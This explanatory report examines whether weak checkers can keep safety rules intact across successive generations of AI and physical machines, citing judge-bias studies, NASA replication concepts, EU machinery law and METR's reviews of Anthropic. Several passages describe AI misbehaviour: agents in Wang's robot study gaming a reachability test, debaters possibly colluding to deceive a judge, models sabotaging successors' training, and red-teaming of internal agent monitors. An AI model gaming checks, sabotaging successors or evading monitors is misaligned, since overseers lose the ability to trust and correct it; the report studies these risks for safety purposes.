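*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows how shared errors distort a model's marks when it judges other models. When two models on one leaderboard both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong options. A judge without an answer key accepts whatever matches its own answer, so it passes mistakes it shares and marks down correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. The judges therefore tended to overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones. A weak checker may likewise reject a stronger successor's good designs and approve errors that it shares.

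Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models used as judges favour models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51 per cent against 41. Like Kim and colleagues, they also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

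In nested oversight, small steps keep each checker close in ability to the model it checks, but the two models are often closely related, with the same training data and blind spots. Small steps also make it harder to compare a successor with the model it would replace. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, a 2025 evaluation, found about 200 per cent more inconsistency in judges' verdicts when the candidate answers were close in quality.

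A weak checker can help here because its errors differ from those of a stronger one. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small judges to a panel of six leading ones raised its evidence from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. On one benchmark, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, against 93.3 per cent for the three best judges alone. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety benchmark where even the best judges averaged only 71 per cent, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 per cent against 68.0. A disagreement between an old checker and a new one could therefore be a good reason for a person to look, even if the new one is usually right.

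### When the checker changes too

In nested oversight, each step has a different checker. So if the pass rate rises from 90 per cent in generation 5 to 95 per cent in generation 10, the candidates may have improved or the later checker may be more lenient. In their census of self-improvement studies, Chen and colleagues call this problem *criterion drift*.

Bringing in an outside auditor solves it only if the auditor has different biases. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the rest of the auditor's error averages out, an audit misstates the true gain by

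λ × (b_final − b_first)

Let b be how much the builder's own judge overrates a system, and λ the share of that bias the auditor also has. Suppose the judge overrates confident safety reports, and ten generations of selection raise the overrating by ten points. An auditor with λ = 0.6 would then report six points of improvement that never happened. Using a model from another company does not guarantee a low λ. In one cited study, judges from other model families also accepted the false answers that a model's own judge had learned to accept.

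To estimate λ, engineers need a reference whose errors are independent of the bias, such as a program that checks the property directly, a panel of experts or a fixed set of cases with known answers. They could test each new checker on the same cases before using it. This would make the checkers comparable, but D20 may write designs unlike any of those cases.

A checker also has to be tested on the kind of work it will check. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgements. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on one benchmark and twentieth on another. Repeating a test may not expose a checker's errors, because the checker can make the same error each time. Two judges were extremely consistent on repeated tests but strongly favoured answers in one position. One of them chose that position about 69 per cent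 of the time, although every answer had appeared in both positions.

In the same tests, the strongest judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the answer key about 96 per cent of the time on questions with objectively correct answers, compared with about 85 per cent when they had to match people's preferences. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, also from 2026, found that larger judges agreed well with people on basic quality and security checks, with a best accuracy score of about 96 per cent. Judges this accurate can do a lot of routine checking, but a 4 per cent error rate is far above what a 50-generation chain can tolerate unless later checks make different mistakes.

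### Is checking easier than building?

The best reason to think that weak checkers can keep up is that checking a solution often takes much less skill than finding it. A small program can check a proof that took great ingenuity to write. People can also verify abilities they don't have. Suppose D20 has built a heat-sensing detector meant to distinguish a kneeling worker from a warm box in images that look identical to the engineers. The engineers can toss a coin to choose which one to put in front of the camera, then record the detector's answer. A detector that cannot tell them apart has a 1 in 2 chance of being right each time, so its chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. The engineers know the correct answer because they arranged the scene, so they don't need to understand how the detector works.

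Computer scientists call exchanges of this kind *interactive proofs*. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published in September 2026, applies the idea to a person deciding whether to accept a language model's answer. The person ignores how persuasive the model is and relies only on checks that each have a limited chance of passing a false claim. Since the model's answers can influence which question comes next, this limit has to hold whatever happened earlier in the conversation. If each check passes a false claim with probability at most β, regardless of what came before, then a false claim passes all k checks with probability at most βᵏ.

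Debate relies on a similar advantage. If one model gives a long argument with a false step in it, a rival can point to that step, so the judge only has to check that step. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits Brown-Cohen and colleagues with mathematical guarantees for one form of debate. In practice, debate depends on the rival objecting, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

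Experiments with people are less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions outside their expertise and let them consult a version of GPT-4 that was right 75 per cent of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. The arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In another study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

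Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. These teams may have succeeded mostly because people answered what they already knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This strategy helps less as models come to know more, and it is not a way to check D20.

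How well a weaker checker can verify a stronger machine therefore depends on the claim being checked. Engineers can fairly test whether a detector recognises a kneeling worker by having a worker kneel in front of it. But the inheritance requirement covers every design system that D20 and its descendants will ever write, and most of those can't be checked because they don't exist yet.

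## What changes when the machines are physical?

D20 produces files, which can be copied exactly, but no two carts are identical, so a cart can be unsafe even when its drawings and program are correct. Suppose D20's controller provably starts braking 4.2 metres from an approaching person. The proof assumes brakes that slow the cart by 2 metres per second every second. In the worst case the proof allows, a cart with brakes only 80 per cent as strong will stop 38 centimetres from the person, and a cart with brakes half as strong will hit them.

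When the successors are physical, the checker must also confirm that each machine matches the approved design. Engineers who test one copy of a program have in effect tested them all, but a good result for one cart is weak evidence about the next. If three carts in a batch of 300 have weak brakes, an inspector who picks 30 at random has a 73 per cent chance of missing all three.

### One description, used twice

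Von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself without copying its defects. NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), a chapter from a 1980 summer study on automation in space, describes his simplest version. The machine moves through a "sea" of spare parts, guided by instructions on a tape. It picks up parts, throws back any that the tape does not specify, and joins the rest until it has built a second machine with a blank tape. Then it copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the new machine on.

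The machine first follows the tape as instructions, then copies it symbol by symbol without interpreting it. Living cells do much the same when they build proteins from DNA and copy the DNA separately.

This gives a checker two separate jobs. The checker can compare the new tape with the original symbol by symbol, without understanding the symbols, but somebody has to measure the new body to find out whether it matches the tape. The separation also stops some faults from being passed on. A worn gear in the parent, for example, need not be copied, because the tape still describes a good one.

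A machine could instead inspect its own body and copy what it finds. Richard Laing showed in the 1970s that this is possible in principle, but such a machine would pass on its wear as well as its design. NASA compares this to the inheritance of acquired characteristics. Self-inspection is more useful as a check, because a machine with a stored description of itself can compare it with its present state and in some cases repair or reject whatever has changed.

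A successor can be faulty even if its tape is clean. If the parent's arm drills every hole a millimetre off centre, the successor will have misplaced holes, perhaps in its own arm. Thompson's compiler was similar, in that the fault was in the compiler and not in the source code it read. The constructor will also build from any tape it receives. NASA gives the example of a virus, which has no machinery of its own and uses a cell's to make more viruses.

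Von Neumann's more rigorous model, a grid of cells that can each be in one of 29 states, includes almost no inspection. A machine on the grid can't determine the state of an arbitrary cell it encounters, so it has to assume its building site is empty. Leaving out inspection was acceptable in a mathematical proof, but a physical factory that never inspected its products would soon fail.

### A factory on the Moon

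The NASA team applied these ideas to a factory that would build more factories from lunar soil. One of its two designs starts with a 100-ton seed, which expands over a year into a disc 120 metres across. It can then make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy of the seed.

To make an iron wheel for one of the factory's mining robots, another mining robot digs up soil and delivers it to a chemical plant, which extracts the iron. A casting robot makes a mould, a furnace melts the metal, and a laser finishes the wheel. Assembly robots fit it to other parts and inspect the result, and a mobile robot takes it to where it is needed. A central computer schedules all this and has to respond to emergencies.

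The factory can copy itself completely only if it can make everything it consists of. The team calls this *closure*, and it applies to materials, energy and information. The last few per cent of the material requires the most processing. The team calculated that a factory made of 18 chemical elements would have to process 45 kilograms of soil for every kilogram of machinery, and 2,984 kilograms if it needed the 84 elements in the team's estimate based on US industry. In both cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would provide more than 90 per cent of the material. NASA therefore suggests that it may be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10 per cent from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

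The team's reasons for importing parts were economic, but imports would also let people stop the chain. If every new factory needs chips from Earth, people can halt replication by withholding them, whatever the factory is programmed to do. This works only while the factory cannot make its own chips, so an improvement in the factory could remove the safeguard without anyone changing a safety rule.

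The study considers having people control the factory remotely from Earth, supervise it while its computer handles routine work, or live in it and help it reproduce. In the team's other design, each factory's constructor controls its replicas until it has built their control systems and handed over command. People outside can override it at any time. Every replica has to inherit that override, like the one-metre rule, or the override will work only on the first factory.

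One growth plan limits each factory to three replicas, after which it switches to making useful products. Three generations give 40 factories. The limit is another constraint that every replica must inherit.

The team proposed starting on Earth, with a robot that builds a duplicate from supplied parts. The duplicate then has to build another, a step they called the *Fertility Test* because it shows that the first robot passed on its ability to reproduce. In a safety version, inspectors would measure the third robot against the original drawings and check that its override works. This would still test only two generations of building, while the inheritance requirement covers all of them.

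### Bits are easier to protect than brakes

Engineers can protect the stored design very well. NASA estimates that the lunar factory's replication program would need no more than about a trillion bits. Suppose copying changes one bit in every 10¹⁵ at random. Each copy then has a 0.1 per cent chance of introducing an error, and the chance of at least one error in 50 successive copies is about 5 per cent.

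An error-detecting code makes undetected copying errors very unlikely. The builder calculates a short number, called a checksum, from the whole file and sends it with the file. The successor repeats the calculation and requests a new copy if the results differ. A random corruption has roughly a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of producing the same 32-bit checksum, so the chance that any of the 50 copies contains an undetected error falls from 5 per cent to about 1 in 86 billion.

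A checksum does not stop someone who changes the design on purpose, because they can calculate a new checksum for the altered file. Engineers can prevent this with a digital signature, which requires a secret key that the design systems do not have. Neither method shows that the original design was safe.

Physical parts can't be verified with a checksum, as software files can. Brake pads wear down, sensors come loose, and a supplier may change the rubber in a tyre without changing its part number. A substitute tyre can match the drawing in every dimension and still grip badly on a wet floor. The builder might even choose the substitute itself because the usual part is out of stock. Inspectors have to check the machines themselves for such faults, and do so repeatedly, since a cart that passed in January may fail in June.

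The best inspection depends on which property matters. For the one-metre rule, inspectors could drive each finished cart at full speed with its heaviest load and measure how far it travels after the command to brake. This tests the combined effect of pads, tyres, weight and delay, including faults that nobody thought to look for. It does not test the detector, which needs its own trials, and somebody has to repeat the braking test during the cart's working life.

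### A measurement has to come from somewhere

An inspector who measures a braking distance relies on a tape measure or laser that somebody also had to check. The NASA team's tests of closure include whether the factory can verify all its own parts. If the factory also makes the gauges, one that reads 1 per cent too long will lead it to accept parts that are 1 per cent too short, including parts for the next gauge.

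Measurement scientists deal with this through *metrological traceability*. A result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a recognised reference, such as the definition of the metre. Each calibration in the chain adds to the uncertainty. If the errors are independent, with standard uncertainties u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, the combined uncertainty is

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²)

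Suppose a calibration laboratory's laser has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 mm. Comparing the workshop's measuring rail with the laser contributes another 0.5 mm, setting up a test rig from the rail contributes 2 mm, and calibrating a cart's range sensor on the rig contributes 10 mm. The combined uncertainty is 10.2 mm, nearly all of it from the last step. Engineers usually double this figure to cover about 95 per cent of cases, so they would add about 20 mm to the cart's braking distance.

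Now suppose the factory calibrates each new cart's sensor against the previous cart's sensor instead of the rig, and each calibration again adds 10 mm.

| Cart | Calibrated on the rig | Calibrated against the previous cart |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| 10th | 10 mm | 32 mm |
| 50th | 10 mm | 71 mm |

By the fiftieth cart, the margin has to be 14 centimetres instead of 2. If every comparison makes the sensor read 2 mm too far, those errors add up directly, and the fiftieth sensor places people about 10 centimetres further away than they are. The remedy is to compare each new sensor with a fixed reference, as it is for software tested only against the version it will replace.

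Calibration laboratories record every link in the chain of comparisons behind a measurement of length or weight, estimate the uncertainty each link adds, and recalibrate instruments before they have had time to drift. Checkers need to do the same for safety rules, but the method depends on having an agreed unit and a way to compare two instruments. There is no agreed unit for how well a machine would recognise a kneeling worker, so the closest substitute is a fixed set of trials kept outside the chain of machines that build their successors.

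### Robots that make robots

A few laboratories have built machines that make other machines. In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell showed a tower of four motorised cubes that assembled a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes. People supplied the cubes, each with its own motor and electronics. NASA had imagined a simpler case, in which a robot "reproduces" by putting a fuse into a finished robot beside it. In both cases nearly all the complexity is in the supplied parts, so inspecting them covers most of what could go wrong.

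In 2015 Luzius Brodbeck, Simon Hauser and Fumiya Iida let a robot arm choose the designs of the robots it built. The arm glued together small cubes, some with motors, measured how far each new robot moved, and used the results to design the next ten. The best robots of the tenth generation moved about twice as fast as the best of the first. The selection took place on real hardware because a design that moves well in simulation can behave quite differently once built. But the arm never built another arm, so people had only one builder to check and could do so at any time.

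The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, run by researchers in Britain and the Netherlands, combined evolved designs with 3D printing. Its Robot Fabricator prints a body, and an arm attaches ready-made "organs" such as wheels, sensors and a controller. Each new robot first learns to use its body, and designs that perform well contribute to later generations.

Guszti Eiben, one of the project's leaders, and colleagues argued in 2021 that robots of this kind should reproduce only in a central facility. People could then stop reproduction by shutting down the facility, whereas they would have to find and stop every robot if the robots carried their own means of reproduction. The facility is also a natural place for inspection, since every new robot has to pass through it.

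The argument is convincing as long as the facility is the only place that can build the robots. Shutting it down doesn't stop robots that have already left, and someone can send a design file to another factory in seconds. If a central factory built the carts, the warehouse managers could easily stop new ones, but they would also need a way to recall the old ones.

In industry, robots have helped to build other robots for decades. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc says its robots assemble other robots with very few people present, sometimes with the lights off. In March 2025 the American company Figure announced a plant with a planned capacity of up to 12,000 humanoid robots a year, and said its own humanoids would help to build them. Both companies are describing their own work, and "robots building robots" can mean anything from one welding step to the whole assembly. To judge these claims,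 an outsider would need to know what share of the steps the robots perform, how often people step in and how many finished machines fail inspection.

The laboratory experiments support only the claim that robots can assemble fairly simple robots from parts made elsewhere. Factory robots handle far more complicated products, but people design those products and lay out the production lines, and chips and many other parts come from outside suppliers. Nothing close to the lunar factory's closure exists in 2026. People can still inspect or stop the process at each of those dependencies.

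### 123 rounds without putting away the mustard

Robots may improve their own software before they build their own bodies. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) had coding agents work on improving a robot's software, using OpenAI models (first GPT-5.6 Sol, later GPT-6 Astra). The robot's main task, in a simulated kitchen, was to move mustard and mayonnaise from the counter to the top shelf of the fridge, which takes about 15 steps. After each round, the agents studied the failures, rewrote the robot's skills or installed new vision and planning models, and submitted their changes for testing. People could repair the tests but not write skills for the robot.

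Each change first had to fix the recorded failure it targeted. It then competed with the old version on new scenes and on a task the agents had never seen. The system accepted dozens of changes over 123 rounds, some of them impressive. For example, when the condiments were out of view, the agents asked for a model that could choose where to look, found a bug in it, and built a working search skill. But the robot never completed the fridge task. In the last 20 rounds, it always failed to find the top shelf in three of the four fridge scenes, and always failed at grasping in the fourth.

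Wang explains how individual improvements can have so little effect. If pⱼ is the chance that step j succeeds once the robot reaches it, the whole task succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ. Raising pⱼ by Δpⱼ therefore raises the chance of success by

(chance of reaching step j) × Δpⱼ × (chance of completing all later steps)

Suppose the robot reaches the grasp in 10 per cent of attempts and, after a successful grasp, completes the remaining steps 5 per cent of the time. Improving the grasp's success rate from 50 to 80 per cent then raises the success rate of the whole task by only 0.15 percentage points. Late steps are also hard to test, because most trials end before reaching them. In one case, an improved grasp won repeated comparisons, including one on the unseen task, but the next five rounds produced no successes.

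The tests were also flawed. For much of the run, they counted an object as reachable if it was inside a sphere around the base of the robot's arm. The agents learned to park the robot so that the object was almost exactly on the sphere's surface. Hundreds of recorded "successes" were within a millimetre of the limit, and the robot could not reach the object from there. About two dozen changes passed without having to show improvement on new scenes. When Wang repeated trials in which the old and new versions had got different results, nearly half of the differences disappeared.

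People made 113 repairs to the tests, instructions and records around the agents, about two for every change the system accepted. The agents exploited mistakes in tests they could not modify. Preventing the builder from modifying a checker, as with the small proof checker K, therefore does not show that the checker measures the right thing.

A wrong record can do as much harm as a wrong test. *Skeptic* (2026), another study of robots that collect skills, describes a robot that failed to pick up a wide, shallow plate. Without checking, the coordinating program recorded that the grasp was infeasible and that later tasks with wide rims could stop after one attempt. When the robot tried the task again, it read this note and failed all 50 trials. Under the study's own method, which checks such claims before storing them, the robot used a grasp learned on another task and succeeded 98 per cent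 of the time.

Wang thinks the robot was usually held back by the surrounding system rather than the agents. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because the project was one run in one simulated kitchen, with no comparison runs, and the models and tests changed along the way. Wang also cites ENPIRE, a system in which coding agents achieved near-perfect success on delicate tasks with real robots, helped by automatic resetting and checking. The 123 rounds measured ability, not safety, but in both cases parts that pass their own tests can still fail when combined.

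### Approving the design, the factory and the machine

Aviation regulators have long treated these questions separately. The US Federal Aviation Administration issues one certificate for a type of aircraft, another for a manufacturer that can build it consistently, and a third for each individual aircraft.

The Boeing 737 MAX has had failures of both design and manufacture. In 2018 and 2019 two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software in the approved design repeatedly pushed their noses down because of false sensor readings. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. US investigators found that workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without four bolts that the design required, and Boeing could not find a record of the removal. Catching both faults would have required checking the design itself as well as inspecting finished aircraft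 against it.

| What the authority approves | In aviation | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Type certificate | The drawings and controller for a model of cart |
| Production | Production certificate | The factory that builds the carts |
| Individual machine | Airworthiness certificate | One particular cart |
| Designer | Design organisation approval, in Europe | D2 |

The last row comes closest to the inheritance requirement. Europe's aviation regulator approves organisations that design aircraft, and an approved organisation can clear minor changes itself. In return, someone other than the original engineers must check the evidence that a design complies. The approval relies on the organisation's people and procedures changing slowly. When D3 replaces D2, the whole designer changes at once, so D2's approval should not carry over automatically.

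Carts come under a different law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery and will replace the Machinery Directive. The first printed version gave the changeover date as 14 January 2027, but IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, lists the corrected date as 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can keep selling machines that they placed on the market under the old rules before then.

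The Regulation requires an outside body to assess six categories of higher-risk product. According to the European Parliament's summary, two of them involve "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning: safety components with this behaviour, and machines with such a system built in to perform a safety function. A cart that kept retraining its own people detector would very probably qualify. It is less clear whether a detector that D2 trained once and then froze would qualify, because the Regulation's list of definitions includes "safety function" and "safety component" but not "self-evolving".

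As in aviation, design and production have separate checks. The list of annexes published by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, includes one procedure for examining a type of machine and another, carried out by the manufacturer, for checking that production conforms to that type. The alternatives are to assess the manufacturer's whole quality system or to examine each machine individually, which would suit a factory whose design changes with every cart.

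The Regulation also limits what a machine may learn. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in advance, and neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. This makes sense for the one-metre limit, but the manufacturer still has the difficult task of showing that a retrained detector has stayed within its limits.

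Under the European Union's definition, a change made after sale is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk to the point where the machine needs certain new protective measures. If the warehouse bolted heavy steel shelves onto its carts, and the carts then needed extra measures to keep them from tipping over, that would qualify. An update that the manufacturer planned from the start would not. So if a manufacturer foresaw a long series of small updates, each slightly worse than the last, this definition would not trigger a fresh assessment of the total change, though the requirements for safe machinery would still apply.

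Under the law, the manufacturer is always a person or company, even when it builds machines for its own use, so the warehouse's owner cannot shift legal responsibility to D2. But D2 is largely outside the Regulation. Machinery must have at least one moving part, and D2, which designs carts, has none. Software counts as a safety component only if someone sells it separately to perform a safety function in a machine. The company that replaces D2 with D3 must show that the new carts are safe, but not that D3 will keep designing safe ones.

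## What do AI developers and regulators check today?

D2 is imaginary, but AI companies already use models to help write, train and test the next ones. People still direct that work. The less they direct it, the more chances there are for a fault to pass unnoticed from one model to the next, so it matters how much of the work AI does now and who checks the result.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

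The best outside evidence comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised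 if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. If Anthropic's speed has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without it Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed. Both the 80 per cent and the 1.9 are uncertain, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

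In this work, AI mostly assists human researchers. In a reply published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look faster than it is. But some growth rates have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much models improved in real use. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times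 during the review, and it has little confidence in its current view.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should. McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, but he accepts that redacting them makes METR's work harder to check.

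There are still some reasons to trust the verdict. METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. The blogger thezvi also reports, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

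### Twelve times as productive?

The companies' own figures are often much higher. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that, in informal polls on the company's chat system, employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence.

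A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by

1/[(1 − f) + f/s]

With s = 12, the company moves twice as fast when f is about 55 per cent. The other 45 per cent, such as waiting for a training run to finish, then takes up most of the time. If AI also takes over some of that remainder, the overall speed can rise sharply without any change in s, reaching 3.75 times the original speed at f = 80 per cent.

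People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had saved them time. Those tools are long out of date, but the result is still a reason to doubt self-reports. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median self-reported change in the value of their work was a factor of 1.4 to 2.

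Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads about a quarter of its research has another weakness. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, as the company noted in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development. A model that rates the work of a closely related model may share its blind spots, as the studies of automated judges found. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, also from September, that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern". This is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

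None of these numbers measures whether a newer model keeps the constraints of the older one. Most of the data METR obtained also concerned speed, including training efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and lines of code. Speed figures can still help a checker judge how little time there may be between generations. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. That is one every five or six weeks, though each model did not necessarily help build the next.

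### When a threshold falls inside the margin of error

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the company's own set of safety rules. The version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold in these circumstances:

- It observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
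- The cause is plausibly AI doing the research, and not more compute or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public report was literally accurate about that indicator but would have given readers the wrong impression.

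METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

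The data cannot settle this, because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 contains 2. They would trigger a policy that acts unless the evidence shows a rate below 2, but not one that acts only when the evidence shows a rate above 2. Anthropic's wording, at least in Cotra's summary, does not make clear which rule applies. The baselines also differ, since the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, whereas METR compared the present with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. A faster baseline would make the same progress look like a smaller acceleration.

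Other companies set different thresholds. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, one criterion for the highest level of AI self-improvement is a generation of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company that had doubled its speed of progress would be past Anthropic's threshold but far short of OpenAI's.

When a company's research process crosses one of these thresholds, a checker knows to look harder, but not where the fault might be. A design system could work twice as fast and still pass the one-metre rule on to every successor, or it could lose the rule without working any faster.

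### Could a model tamper with its successor?

Anthropic's *sabotage risk reports* come closest to addressing this question. They assess whether a model might act on its own, against its developer's wishes, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The early 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 covers several ways a model could do this through its successors. The model might poison future models' training data, plant weaknesses in code that a later model could exploit, or deliberately do poor safety research.

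A sabotage risk report makes two main claims. The first, based on tests of the model's behaviour, is that the model probably has no settled wish to do harm. The second, based on monitoring, code review and limits on access, is that it would have trouble doing harm undetected. Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR has since reviewed the Opus 4.6 report with full access to the text. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence clearly presented on the whole, but identified some places where further analysis would help.

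METR acknowledged that its reviewers in the 2025 pilot had to take many of Anthropic's answers on good faith and did not think the process would be reliable if a developer tried to game it.

Reviewers can find faults in a company's case, though. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and judged in May that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. One problem was the company's use of a staff survey, since METR's earlier work had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Another was that the argument left out the danger of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also raises this problem. Anthropic planned changes to the report in response, and METR reviewed those too.

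*Updates* lists the work of this kind that METR has completed. The table groups the main items from roughly the past year by what they examined.

| METR's work | Published | What it examined |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report, Opus 4 and 4.1 | 28 October 2025 | The developer's argument about a model |
| Sabotage report, Opus 4.6 | 12 March 2026 | The developer's argument about a model |
| Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents | 26 March 2026 | A safeguard around the builders |
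| Automated research, February risk report | 8 May 2026 | The developer's argument about its research |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before release | 26 June 2026 | The product |
| Claude Opus 5.5, before release | 22 September 2026 | The product |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings, August risk report | 20 October 2026 | The developer's argument about its models |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents | 22 October 2026 | A safeguard around the builders |
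| Automated research, August risk report | 5 November 2026 | The developer's argument about its research |

The monitoring tests bear most directly on whether successors inherit safety rules. Inside an AI company, agents write training code, prepare data and run evaluations, and a monitor is a program meant to detect when an agent changes something it was not asked to change. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found previously unknown vulnerabilities. Such tests are useful because a company can repair the weaknesses it knows about, but these results also mean that an argument that relied on the monitor was weaker than it had seemed.

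Even a sound sabotage report covers only part of the inheritance requirement, because it assesses only whether a model would deliberately harm its successor and avoid detection. Faults can also arise without any intent to sabotage. The student models that came to prefer owls had teachers that were only listing numbers, and the agents that learned to skip certificate checks were trying to pass a test. A company could show that its current model wouldn't sabotage a successor and still train that successor on data that fails to pass on a safety rule.

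Filling this gap would require comparing the two models on the same constraints and describing what the first contributed to the second. System cards, the documents that companies publish with a new model, often include safety scores beside those of earlier models. These scores provide part of the comparison, but they have the same weakness as any test against an incumbent. The cards now also mention acceleration. Claude Haiku 5.5's card gave a figure of 1.7, which was lower than METR's because it excluded models that Anthropic had not yet released.

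Reviews also arrive late. METR's judgement on the models of 15 July appeared 16 weeks later, by which time Anthropic had finished training at least two more. The May review explicitly excluded Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that already existed. At twice the old pace, developers make as much progress during a 16-week delay as they used to make in 32 weeks.

### Making the case before training goes on

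Most of the checks described so far apply to finished models, but in September 2026 OpenAI proposed that frontier training runs should need a safety case to continue. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, which here would be the training itself. Industries such as nuclear power and railways have long required safety cases for plants and signalling.

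This makes sense because a modern model may act while it trains. It runs programs, uses tools and tries out solutions, so it can cause harm before anyone decides whether to release it. It may also be helping with other research by then. If D1 were training D2, a safety case for the run might claim that:

- D1 cannot change D2's training scenes without leaving a record that an engineer will read.
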